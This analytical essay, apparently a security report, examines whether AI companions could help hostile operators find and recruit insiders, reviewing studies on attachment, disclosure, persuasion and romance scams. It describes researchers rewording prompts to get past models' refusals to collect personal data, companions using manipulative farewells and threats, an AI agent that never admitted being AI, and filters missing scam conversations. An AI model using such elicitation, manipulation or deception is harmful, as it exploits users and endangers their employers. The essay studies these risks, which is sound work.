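OpenAI can observe people who use ChatGPT without being paid to. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Jason Phang and colleagues used software to search over 4 million conversations for signs of emotional engagement and surveyed more than 4,000 users. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a joint summary with the MIT Media Lab, reports that the vast majority of conversations contained no such signs. Even among the heaviest users of the voice feature, only a small group talked to ChatGPT emotionally much of the time, and its members were more likely to say they considered ChatGPT a friend.

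The same collaboration ran a four-week trial with 981 people. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) first reported the results in March 2025. The researchers randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. The joint summary described mixed effects, and voice seemed helpful with brief use but harmful with heavier use. However, the abstract of the revised paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects from any assigned condition.

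According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, the people with the worst mental and social outcomes were those who used ChatGPT the most. Participants who tended to attach strongly in their human relationships, or who saw the AI as a friend, were also more likely to fare badly. These correlations don't show that heavy use harmed anyone, since unhappy people may use a chatbot more, but they suggest that an attacker who could read the conversations would have some idea of whom to target.

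OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that roughly 0.15% of weekly users may be unusually attached to ChatGPT, and that about 0.03% of messages show signs of such attachment. These signs include an exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of real relationships, wellbeing or obligations. As Platformer noted, ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people.

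Kirk's 23% is about 150 times OpenAI's 0.15%, but the two figures are compatible because Kirk counted small changes in how people answered questions, whereas OpenAI counted conversations in which something looked wrong. OpenAI's method also misses deeply attached users who never say so in a message and, as the company concedes, flags some people wrongly. The true share of strongly attached users is presumably between the two figures, and probably much closer to 0.15%.

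### Whether companions relieve loneliness

Many people say they turn to companions because they are lonely, and there is decent evidence that it helps, at least for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, found that many users credited companion apps with relieving their loneliness in reviews. It also reports an experiment in which talking with a companion reduced loneliness about as much as interacting with another person did. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a trial with 120 severely lonely college students, in which those who used Replika regularly became less lonely. They followed a detailed plan that included academic help as well as emotional support, so companionship may not explain all of the improvement.

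Other experiments found no benefit. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games. Overall, Replika made no significant difference to their social health or relationships. The people who most wanted company were more likely to see the chatbot as humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported that it had a greater effect on their interactions with family and friends. Guingrich and Graziano think that seeing the chatbot as humanlike drives this greater effect. If so, an average across all participants would hide the effects on people who most want company, the group that matters most here.

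Some of the disagreement comes from the length of the studies. Participants in Kirk's trial were in a better mood just after talking but showed no improvement after a month. A researcher who asked only after each conversation would have reported a benefit. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* (2026) describes Finnish research that points to a similar pattern outside the laboratory.

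How much a companion seems to help also depends on the comparison, since it may relieve loneliness better than an evening alone but less well than contact with another person. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports an experiment in which people who texted a randomly chosen peer every day became less lonely over time, while a highly supportive chatbot helped less.

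Lonely people seek out AI companions, which biases studies of existing users. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a study in which 90% of student users were lonely, versus 53% of comparable students. A one-time survey of such users would make companions look harmful even if they were helping. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Folk and Dunn tried to separate cause from effect by surveying about 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over a year.

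According to the abstract of *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, people who increased their social use of chatbots later felt more emotionally isolated, as measured by a single question. But when Folk and Dunn used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, they found that poorly connected people went on to use chatbots more, and did not find that chatbot use made people less connected. A companion might also improve one outcome while harming another, as in the research described in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026).

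The longest study of a dedicated companion app, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. By then 108 of the 439, roughly a quarter, had stopped using it. Among the 331 who stayed, the number who described the chatbot at least partly as company rose from 173 to 217, though fewer than 4% called it a romantic partner. People who had used it intensively at the start were more likely to continue, but those who had confided in it most were not.

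Sustained use was linked to lower wellbeing, mainly because heavier users spent less time with other people in person. The links were weak, and Zhang's team measured chatbot use, time with other people and wellbeing in the same follow-up survey, so it is hard to say which came first. Nearly two thirds of the original group had also dropped out.

Someone trying to recruit an insider may benefit whether an AI companion relieves the user's loneliness or takes the place of friends. Relief gives the user a good reason to return, and having fewer friends leaves fewer people to notice that something is wrong. A good case officer wants to be the one person who understands the target, and a lonely user may come to see a companion that way without any prompting.

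### When a companion changes or disappears

Operators have repeatedly changed or shut down companions, so evidence of attachment isn't limited to questionnaires in which people imagine or rate a loss. In February 2023, Replika's companions abruptly began rejecting the sexual advances that many users were used to making. Vice reported that users were in crisis and quoted one of them in its headline: "It's Hurting Like Hell". Later that year a smaller app, Soulmate, shut down, and Business Insider described its users as grieving for dead lovers. Kirk and colleagues cite both reports as circumstantial evidence of separation distress, which seems the right weight to give them because journalists look for the people who are suffering most.

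AISI tried to measure the reaction on a larger scale by studying a Reddit forum for Character.AI, with about 2.5 million users, during service outages. In one outage in June, the hourly number of posts rose to more than 30 times the average. The surge alone proves little, because people also complain when their bank's website fails. The content of the posts is stronger evidence of attachment. Large numbers of posters described anxiety, restlessness, poor sleep or neglected responsibilities, which few people would do about a bank outage, and some called it withdrawal. They were diagnosing themselves, and some may have been joking.

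General-purpose chatbots provoke similar feelings. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes it as better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. Many users missed the warmth of the previous model, GPT-4o, and demanded that OpenAI bring it back, which it did for paying customers within days. Users protested again when OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Some had lost a tool that suited their work, so we can't infer from the protests how many felt they had lost something like a friend.

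A companion can also hurt someone while it is still available. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of how companion users come to harm, describes a participant whose companion asked for his name just after he had confided that his wife was cheating on him. Another participant was sad to be venting to an AI because "it feels like I have no one else". Users who had got used to a certain kind of attention suffered when the companion's behaviour changed.

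These episodes matter for security because they show that the operator can cause or end a user's distress at will. One recruiting technique Burkett lists is to warn a source that the recruiter's superiors will end the relationship unless the source proves useful. Anyone who controlled a companion could make the same threat convincingly. Some commercial companions already discourage users from leaving. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) describes one that threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up.

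### People with clearances or privileged access

The large trials and surveys recruited members of the public or users of a particular app, so they provide no direct evidence about people with security clearances or administrator passwords. Kirk and colleagues, for instance, checked their results against age, gender, education, income, ethnicity, disability and religion, but not occupation. Campbell's suggestion that secrecy at work makes cleared staff unusually open to companions is plausible, but none of this research tests it.

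We can make a rough guess from general figures about how likely insiders are to use AI companions. In Kirk's survey, younger people were more likely to have used AI for company, and heavy users of AI were 11 times as likely as others to have done so. Systems administrators and programmers use AI a great deal at work, so the employees with the most valuable passwords may well be more likely than most to use companions. Security vetting could make them less likely to if it screens out people who are isolated or in distress, though it usually happens years before an employee starts using a companion app.

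If everyone in an organisation of 5,000 used ChatGPT each week and resembled its users in general, seven or eight of them would show signs of heightened attachment in a given week, at OpenAI's figure of 0.15%. Perhaps one or two of those would have access worth stealing. That is enough for the first premise to hold in a large organisation, but an attacker would first have to find these few people.

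## What people tell chatbots and how more can be drawn out

An attacker could find the few useful insiders among a companion's users by reading what users write about themselves. This depends on the second premise, that people tell companions things an adversary could use. There is good evidence that people confide in chatbots, and one careful experiment examined how a chatbot can get them to say more. There is much less evidence on whether people share secrets they have a duty to protect.

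### Why people confide in machines

People often keep things to themselves because they fear what the listener will think. *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (2025), a paper on conversational software, identifies this fear as a common theme in earlier research. It cites an experiment by Pickard and colleagues in which people were more willing to disclose to an "algorithm" than to a person or an AI assistant. Giving a companion a name and a personality may therefore reduce a machine's advantage in getting people to disclose. Studies conflict on whether a stronger social presence makes people say more or less.

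People also think of machines as private. *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging* (2024) describes research by Sundar and colleagues on the "machine heuristic", a rule of thumb that machines handle information more securely than people do. In Scientific American, Campbell quotes a Replika user who had told the companion "things from my past that no one else on this planet knows about". A chatbot won't repeat such things to the user's colleagues, but its operator normally keeps a word-for-word record, which is far more useful to a stranger than a friend's memory of the same conversation.

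The third reason is reciprocity. People tend to confide in those who confide in them, and they seem to do so even with software. Lee and colleagues, whose work the health-messaging paper also covers, found that people told more to a mental health chatbot that disclosed information about itself. A language model has no personal life to disclose, so the operator or the model has to make one up. It also helps to make small talk, ask for information one item at a time or, as in Kirk's trial, keep to emotional topics, and case officers use all of these techniques with human targets.

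### The King's College London trial

Most research on what people tell language models has looked at ordinary chatbots. For *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues instead built chatbots to collect personal details and tested them on 502 people. They ran everything on university computers so that no outside company would receive the conversations.

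The researchers made twelve chatbots by combining four strategies with three freely available models, two small and one large. The ordinary chatbots had only their standard instructions. The direct chatbots asked for personal information in every exchange. The benefit-first chatbots answered the user's question or request before asking for anything. The reciprocal chatbots did the same, but also sympathised, told short stories about other people's similar experiences, avoided judgement and promised confidentiality.

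The strategies differed only in the instructions each model received. All three models refused a plain instruction to collect personal information, but the researchers got around the refusals by rewording the instruction. No model had to be retrained, and the small models could run on some phones.

Each participant talked with one randomly chosen chatbot about any subject they liked, then answered questions about risk, trust and their own honesty. The researchers told participants only that the study was about their experience of the conversation, then explained its real purpose at the end and let them withdraw their data. Software counted the personal details in each conversation, using 103 categories, and its results largely matched a researcher's hand check of 60 conversations.

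To find out how often people lied, the researchers checked some answers against the recruitment platform's records. They confirmed 40 cases of false details, which the last column of the table lists by strategy.

| Chatbot | Personal details obtained | How risky users thought it | Confirmed cases of false details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Almost none | Low | 3 |
| Direct | Most, about equal with benefit-first | High | 16 |
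| Benefit-first | Most, about equal with direct | High | 17 |
| Reciprocal | Fewer than direct or benefit-first, but many more than ordinary | Lowest of the three that collected data | 4 |

More than 90% of the people who talked with a data-collecting chatbot disclosed something personal. The researchers offered another 50 people a form that promised a more personalised chat in return for their details, and 24% filled in any of it. The comparison slightly overstates the chatbots' advantage, because people could skip the form with one click before any conversation had begun.

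Zhan and colleagues call the reciprocal strategy the most effective, although the direct and benefit-first chatbots obtained more details. Their judgement is still reasonable, because some of the details counted for those two chatbots were false or too vague to be useful. One participant asked the benefit-first chatbot to call them "Knight", and another told the direct chatbot only that they came from Europe.

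Users showed discomfort in about a third of conversations with the direct chatbot and about a fifth of those with the benefit-first one. "I felt like I was being interrogated," one wrote of the direct chatbot. Nobody reported discomfort with the reciprocal chatbot, and people trusted it as much as the ordinary one, even though all three data-collecting chatbots asked for personal information about equally often. But a few people found the reciprocal chatbot's stories fake, and one told the chatbot that it was just an AI and didn't need the information.

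Avoiding suspicion matters more to a recruiter than collecting a lot of information on the first day. Users will probably come back the next day if they feel understood, but they can delete the app or mention it to a security officer if they feel interrogated. Ordinary commercial companions also use the reciprocal manner, so someone reading the transcripts afterwards would struggle to tell a hostile companion's questions from the friendly interest the user signed up for.

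The large model got more details than either small one, although users complained that it asked several questions at once. The best models of late 2026 are far more capable than any of the three, so users might well disclose more if the trial were repeated with them.

### From personal details to work secrets

The participants most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country, followed by gender, nationality and job title. They disclosed health conditions and income less often. All of this was their own information, which they hadn't promised to protect and didn't risk prison by revealing. The researchers did not test whether anyone would reveal an employer's secrets. Each participant also had only one conversation, with a chatbot they had no attachment to, and knew they were in a study. We can't infer from this that an engineer with a security clearance would describe a classified radar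 to a companion, even a sympathetic one.

One conversation was more relevant to insider recruitment. A participant told a benefit-first chatbot that they were thinking of changing jobs, and it asked what was making them uncertain. They said they loved the job but felt awkward with their colleagues and were poorly paid. The chatbot then asked for their name and age, which annoyed them because they wanted careers advice. The participant had freely given the answer about pay and colleagues, which would have interested a case officer much more than their name and age.

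The evidence that people put confidential work material into chatbots comes mainly from tools they use to do their jobs. In *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026), two-thirds of office workers admitted secretly using AI tools their employers had banned, and workers admitted giving public tools confidential data. *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year* (Palmer, 2026) reports a 93% rise in employees' attempts to upload sensitive data. Workers are also giving AI tools their logins and passwords, according to *'The risks of AI spread faster'* (Moore, 2026). Senior staff may be the least careful. TechRadar's *New study finds bosses are far more comfortable sharing work documents* describes managers who were more willing than their employees to share work documents with AI, and managers usually have access to more of them.

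These workers were trying to finish a task, and most office workers have no security clearance. The reports show that a ban doesn't stop people from sharing work material when sharing it is convenient, but they reveal little about what people confide to a companion. The difference between sharing work material and confiding matters less for a general-purpose chatbot, since an attacker who could read its conversations would get both the pasted documents and the confidences.

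### How harmless remarks add up

An adversary may not need secrets. Suppose Ruth, the administrator at the radar firm, is careful never to mention a classified fact. Over six weeks, she makes four remarks to her companion.

| What Ruth mentions | What it reveals about the firm | What it reveals about Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| She is on the late shift until 2 a.m., alone except for a guard | When one person looks after the servers | She is tired and has nobody to talk to |
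| Martin, who checks her changes, is away for the first half of March | Who does the checking, and when he can't | She relies on Martin |
| The sea trial has slipped from March to June | A delay that the firm may not have announced | She is under pressure |
| The team leader's job went to a man she trained | Who now runs the team | She feels undervalued by her managers |

Ruth might say any of these things to a hairdresser, but together they show that for two weeks in March, a tired and resentful administrator will be alone with the servers while the colleague who checks her work is away. An outsider who telephoned her late at night could mention Martin and the delayed trial to sound like part of the firm, and could trick her even if she remained completely loyal. For someone who wanted to recruit her, the useful detail would be that she wants recognition and isn't getting it at work, which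 is the ego motive in MICE.

A transcript preserves everything a person tells a chatbot, most of which a hairdresser would forget. A language model can search thousands of transcripts for people who work alone or have just missed a promotion. Research that Zhan and colleagues cite found that models could infer a writer's location, income, age and sex from text, even when some of the details were missing or slightly wrong.

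A false name would not protect Ruth much. If 60 of the firm's 5,000 employees ran servers and eight of them worked late shifts, Martin's holiday dates might be enough to identify her. Zhan's team had participants' permission to publish anonymised conversations but decided against it, because a few career dates could lead a reader to someone's LinkedIn profile.

The example makes the attacker's work look easier than it would be. In real conversations, the four remarks would be scattered among hundreds of others about dinner and television, and some would soon be out of date, for example if Martin cancelled his holiday.

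### Agents that can read the accounts

A companion has to either wait for Ruth to mention Martin's holiday or steer the conversation towards it. A personal agent, an AI system that carries out tasks through a user's accounts, could find the dates in her calendar. Two large companies launched such agents in September 2026.

Meta launched its agent, Muse, on September 8 for adults in the United States. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) reports that people can message it in its own app or in WhatsApp, and that it can send email, book travel and fill out forms. *Meta launches Muse AI assistant* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Muse can connect to a user's email, calendar and health information.

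OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, on September 29 for subscribers to its Pro plan, and extended them to the cheaper Plus plan on December 2. Each Dot has its own computer and works in whatever apps the user connects. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that a Dot can now also sign in to websites through a password manager. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says a Dot might notice, without being asked, that the user's internet bill has risen or that a television they bought a few weeks earlier has dropped in price. A Dot has to look through bills and receipts to notice these things.

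Dots have reached workplaces too. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, they became available by default to eligible business customers on ChatGPT's Enterprise plan on November 18, unless an administrator opted out. Employees still create their own Dots and choose which apps to connect, but a security department that doesn't want employees using Dots now has to take steps to prevent it.

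A new Dot starts with what ChatGPT already remembers about its user. Because many people use ChatGPT for both work and companionship, the same agent could have notes on someone's divorce and access to their inbox. Someone reading Ruth's email might learn who got the team leader's job, but would probably need her chatbot conversations to learn how much she minded. Whoever controlled such an agent would have much less need to elicit facts from her, though elicitation would still help them learn about her feelings.

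Defence organisations normally keep classified networks separate from the internet, so an employee couldn't simply connect one to a consumer AI agent. But the employee's personal inbox and calendar can contain shift times, payslips, medical appointments and colleagues' names.

Meta and OpenAI have both added safeguards against unwanted actions. *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026) reports that a second agent, Sentinel, helps stop Muse from doing things online that the user hasn't approved. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before a Dot acts. These checks may do less to limit what the agents read, since a user who connects an inbox has already agreed to let the agent read it. Meta has also promised to keep Muse conversations away from advertising, according to *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent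 that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026), but that promise would not bind an intruder.

The danger to insiders here is inferred from how these two products work, and both are only a few months old. People may also come to treat such agents as more than tools. In *OpenAI's Dots* (2026), the reviewer John Voorhees says he named his Dot "Puck" and was using it more and more within days.

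## Whether a companion can change what people believe and do

An attacker who learns from Ruth's conversations that she feels undervalued at the radar firm still has to get her to act on that feeling. The third premise is that people attached to a companion will do what it suggests, even when they lose something by doing so. Researchers have tested parts of this premise, from keeping someone in a chat for another minute to getting them to install an app.

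### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, treats manipulation as one kind of persuasion. A rational persuader openly offers facts and reasons that the other person can weigh and reject. A manipulator gets around that weighing, for example by misrepresenting the facts or exploiting a known bias. Coercion is different because it takes options away, as when a stranger threatens to publish Ruth's messages about her affair.

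They also distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome. A manipulator wrongs the target by trying to subvert their judgement, even if the attempt fails. The European Union's AI Act is narrower and prohibits manipulative techniques only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Ruth's employer would care mostly about the outcome, and honest persuasion could also produce a bad one. A companion could lead her to leak documents without manipulating her, by telling her only true things about civilians killed by the navy that buys her firm's radar.

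A harder case is a companion that says it will be sad if the user leaves. A friend's sadness would be a good reason to stay a little longer, but a language model computes nothing between messages, so no companion is sad while the user is away. The statement is manipulative because it gives the user a false reason to stay and relies on their kindness.

A user might object that she chose a clingy character and knowingly enjoys the line as she would in a play. That seems fair, and it suggests asking whether the line would still work if she knew that the operator had added it to lengthen sessions. If she would still be happy to stay, it is closer to entertainment, but if she would feel used, its effect depended on her not knowing. Timing also matters, because a companion that brings up its sadness only when she tries to leave is interfering with a decision she has already made.

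### Keeping people in the conversation

Some users say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app, which gives the software a chance to reply. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations on three systems, and in more than half of some of the longest ones. It then examined how six popular companion apps respond to a farewell. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and said goodbye.

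In the five apps that used manipulation, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies. Unlike the others, it sold no premium extras at the time. Flourish shows that a companion can let users leave without manipulating them, but we can't tell from one app whether its mission, its business model or its instructions made the difference.

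To measure the effect of these replies, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built for the study and then say goodbye. The companion answered with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, chosen at random, and the person could then leave or keep talking. Another 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to quit such an app.

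| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time people stayed | Messages they sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | n/a | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| The companion will suffer | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
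| A hint at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Role-played physical restraint | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |

The remaining 3% of manipulative replies simply ignored the goodbye, and the researchers did not test that tactic.

In the paper, manipulative farewells increased engagement by up to 14 times. The ratio is large because people who got a neutral farewell sent almost nothing afterwards, and the most effective farewell kept people for only about 80 seconds longer. They stayed out of curiosity or anger, and neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the effect. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In three quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% the person was polite about it. One participant reassured a companion that had said it feared being left alone.

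Telling people that the companion would suffer, the hard case above, was among the least effective tactics and caused a lot of resentment. People stayed longest after the hint ("before you go, I want to say one more thing"), and they resented it no more than a neutral farewell. A hostile operator would presumably prefer the hint. But it worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it doesn't seem to depend on a bond, and we can infer little from the experiment about what an attached user would do.

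Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, and most shared excerpts from their chats. One woman's companion repeatedly asked whether she really loved him, and she kept swearing that she did. Another woman's companion acted jealous of her boyfriend, so she began calling the boyfriend "my boy best friend" in their chats. A third woman's companion blocked her whenever they quarrelled. She used up her free messages winning him back and then had to pay for more.

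These users gave reassurance, small concessions and money, which would be more useful to a recruiter than 80 extra seconds of chat. The pressure also drove people away. The woman whose companion threatened suicide when she wanted to break up was frightened, and is now scared to try another AI relationship.

Chen and Hiniker call such tactics "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning interface patterns that benefit the product by exploiting people's impulse to build and tend relationships. Although the term suggests deliberate design, the company may never have intended the suicidal companion's threat, because a user created that character and based it on a mentally ill figure from a book. The study had only 16 volunteers, some of whom had already posted publicly about their relationships, so it can show that these tactics occur but not how often.

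Attachment can also keep people coming back to a companion that doesn't pressure them to stay when they try to leave. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* warns of a possible cycle in which using a warm AI makes people want more AI companionship later.

### Changing opinions

The largest experiments on AI persuasion concern politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the results with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

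The average setup moved opinion by about 9 points. The researchers randomly assigned the models different rhetorical strategies, and presenting a lot of facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out their experiences both did worse than the simple instruction.

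Personalisation added only 0.43 points on average, and never more than one point. The methods included giving some models the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and training others on data that also included age, gender, party and similar details.

This experiment did not test intimacy, since its participants had no history with the models, though warnings about companions sometimes cite it as if it had. Its finding on personalisation doesn't refute those warnings either, because nine demographic facts are a poor substitute for the details a companion may have about its user's divorce, her debts and her quarrel with her manager.

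A smaller experiment, *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), came closer to testing warmth. In it, 407 people decided whether to approve an expert-recommended budget for a fictional flood barrier, then talked with an assistant that argued against the experts. Some assistants used praise and emojis, some explained everything in terms of the person's job or hobbies, some did both, and some did neither. The plain assistant was the most persuasive. Warmth and tailoring each made the assistant less persuasive when used alone, but an assistant that combined them was roughly as persuasive as the plain one. In every group, most people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the chat. This is decent evidence that adding friendliness to an argument doesn't make it more persuasive, but the experiment didn't test the effect of a companion someone has talked to regularly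 for a year.

The case that intimacy does help rests mostly on argument. E-International Relations' *AI Companions and the Threat of Weaponized Synthetic Intimacy* argues that states could use "synthetic intimacy", the closeness people feel towards artificial systems, for propaganda. Models already give different accounts of world events depending on where their developers are based. A companion could deliver such an account as comfort or advice, where no journalist or official could see it and reply. The essay imagines a Russian companion that offers mental health support while gently presenting the war in Ukraine as defence against NATO. It adds that a user the companion had helped through a divorce might refuse to believe it was a foreign agent.

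The essay reports no experiment, and its examples are hypothetical. Its point about privacy is sound. Its central claim, that an emotional bond makes propaganda more effective, is plausible but untested. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect support. It notes that the persuaders in its own study were strangers to their audience, and that messages within existing relationships can be unusually effective.

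A companion's clearest advantage may be access to its user. The political experiments paid people to engage with a dense argument, and the researchers doubt that many would do so voluntarily. A companion's user already comes back every evening. Repetition could matter a lot, because the effect of one conversation fades. When the 2026 team contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. None of these studies tested whether nightly conversations would sustain the effect.

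The same team found that AI was more persuasive than every group of humans they tested. It beat elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points. Its advantage seemed to come from volume, since it wrote nearly 300 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the debaters, who by then had trained against it for about eight hours. A companion that chats in a sentence or two, as Lita did, would lose this advantage, but it might still argue as well as an elite debater.

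### From opinions to actions

A recruiter needs people to act, and a change of opinion is a poor guide to whether they will. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, the conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the models and strategies that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Presenting facts about the issue was the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the least effective for getting signatures, although it still increased them. Asking for small commitments first, which is the commitment principle in RASCLS, produced more signatures, and mixing all the techniques produced the most.

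The conversations changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the cause, but behaviour mostly among people who already did. If this carries over to insiders, a companion would be more likely to get Ruth to act on a grievance she already has than to turn a contented employee into a spy.

Donations followed a similar pattern. In the 2026 comparison with human persuaders, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. They gave about 21 pence more than a control group after talking with AI, and about 7 pence more after talking with professional fundraisers. When the researchers offered a new bonus four and a half months later, they could no longer detect either effect.

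Knowing that a chatbot is trying to influence them doesn't seem to protect people much. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found that 61.2% of people chose a sponsored product when a chatbot promoted it. When the researchers labelled the sponsored products and warned people in advance, 55.5% still did. The rate fell much further, to 40.7%, when the researchers told the chatbot to hide its persuasive intent. An intelligence service could hardly avoid hiding its intent, so its chatbot would probably be less persuasive too.

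The DeepMind team ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, in which the model Gemini 3 Pro pursued a hidden goal. The model was able to change participants' beliefs and behaviour, but it did not consistently succeed more often when it used manipulative tactics more often. A security officer who counted manipulative phrases in a transcript would therefore learn little about whether the manipulation had worked on the employee.

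### The romance-scam experiment

Research on fraud provides the closest experiment to a recruitment, in which someone builds trust over days and then asks for something. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance-baiting, a scam in which criminals court victims by text for weeks and then steer them into fake cryptocurrency investments. They interviewed five victims and 145 people from inside the trade in Southeast Asia. Most of the 145 were low-level scammers, many of them forced into the work by traffickers.

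In these scams, low-level workers follow scripts to make contact and build trust, then hand the victim to a senior colleague who gets the money. In one operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on contact and trust-building. The paper's claim that 87% of scam labour is suited to automation rests on this one workplace and may not hold elsewhere. All 34 people whom the researchers asked about AI from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. None described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Forced labour was still cheaper than paying for the software, and the bosses didn't trust a machine with the final request for money.

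The researchers then tested whether AI could do the trust-building. They told 22 volunteers that for a week they would text two people on WhatsApp, each for at least 15 minutes a day. Only one partner was a person. The other was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Both partners had invented backgrounds and followed a daily plan based on scammers' playbooks, but kept the conversations platonic. Extra software made the AI seem human by breaking up its messages, adding typing errors, delaying its replies and restarting the conversation after a long silence.

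On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Volunteers complied with 46% of the AI's requests and 18% of the human's. They also reported more emotional trust in the AI than in the human and sent it most of their messages. One called talking to it "almost addictive".

With 22 people, those percentages mean that about ten obeyed the AI and four obeyed the human. Everyone faced both partners, so the strength of the result depends on how many people obeyed both. If all four who obeyed the human also obeyed the AI, a standard exact test gives a probability of about 3% that a gap this large would arise by chance. If one of the four obeyed only the human, the probability rises to about 7%. The result is suggestive, but the gap could easily be smaller in a larger trial.

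The comparison also wasn't quite fair. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, and some people may have had more use for the first. The human partners came from the lead author's university, had six hours of training, and did the texting as part of their ordinary jobs. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice and much stronger reasons to succeed. A case officer would be better still. The experiment shows that AI can beat a novice at this, but not that it can beat an experienced scammer or case officer.

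Unlike a companion's user, the volunteers believed they were talking to a human. Knowing that they are talking to an AI might make people more guarded, or less guarded if they assume that a machine has no motives. The sponsored-product results suggest that this knowledge wouldn't fully protect them, but those results concerned shopping. The volunteers could also reasonably assume that nothing in a university study would hurt them.

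Installing an app is a small request, but it can be dangerous. Hamas and the operators of "Marcella Flores" worked hard to get targets to install or open a single file. A 46% compliance rate would be excellent for an attacker who needs only a foothold on a device.

### Whether safeguards would notice

Gressel's team also tested two protections. One is that AI developers generally expect their models to disclose that they are AI when asked. The researchers gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 the agent's human persona and asked each model five versions of "are you an AI?", 20 times each. None disclosed it in 300 attempts. These models are now well behind the best, so newer ones may do better. This failure matters less for companions, because their users already know they are talking to an AI.

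In the second, more relevant test, the researchers generated 250 week-long romance-baiting conversations and ran them through three commercial safety filters. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged only 2% of them, compared with 98% of a set of tax scams. OpenAI's filter flagged 19% of the romance conversations, and Google's under 2%. The researchers inspected the flagged romance messages and found that all were false alarms. For example, one filter had classed a fond remark about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

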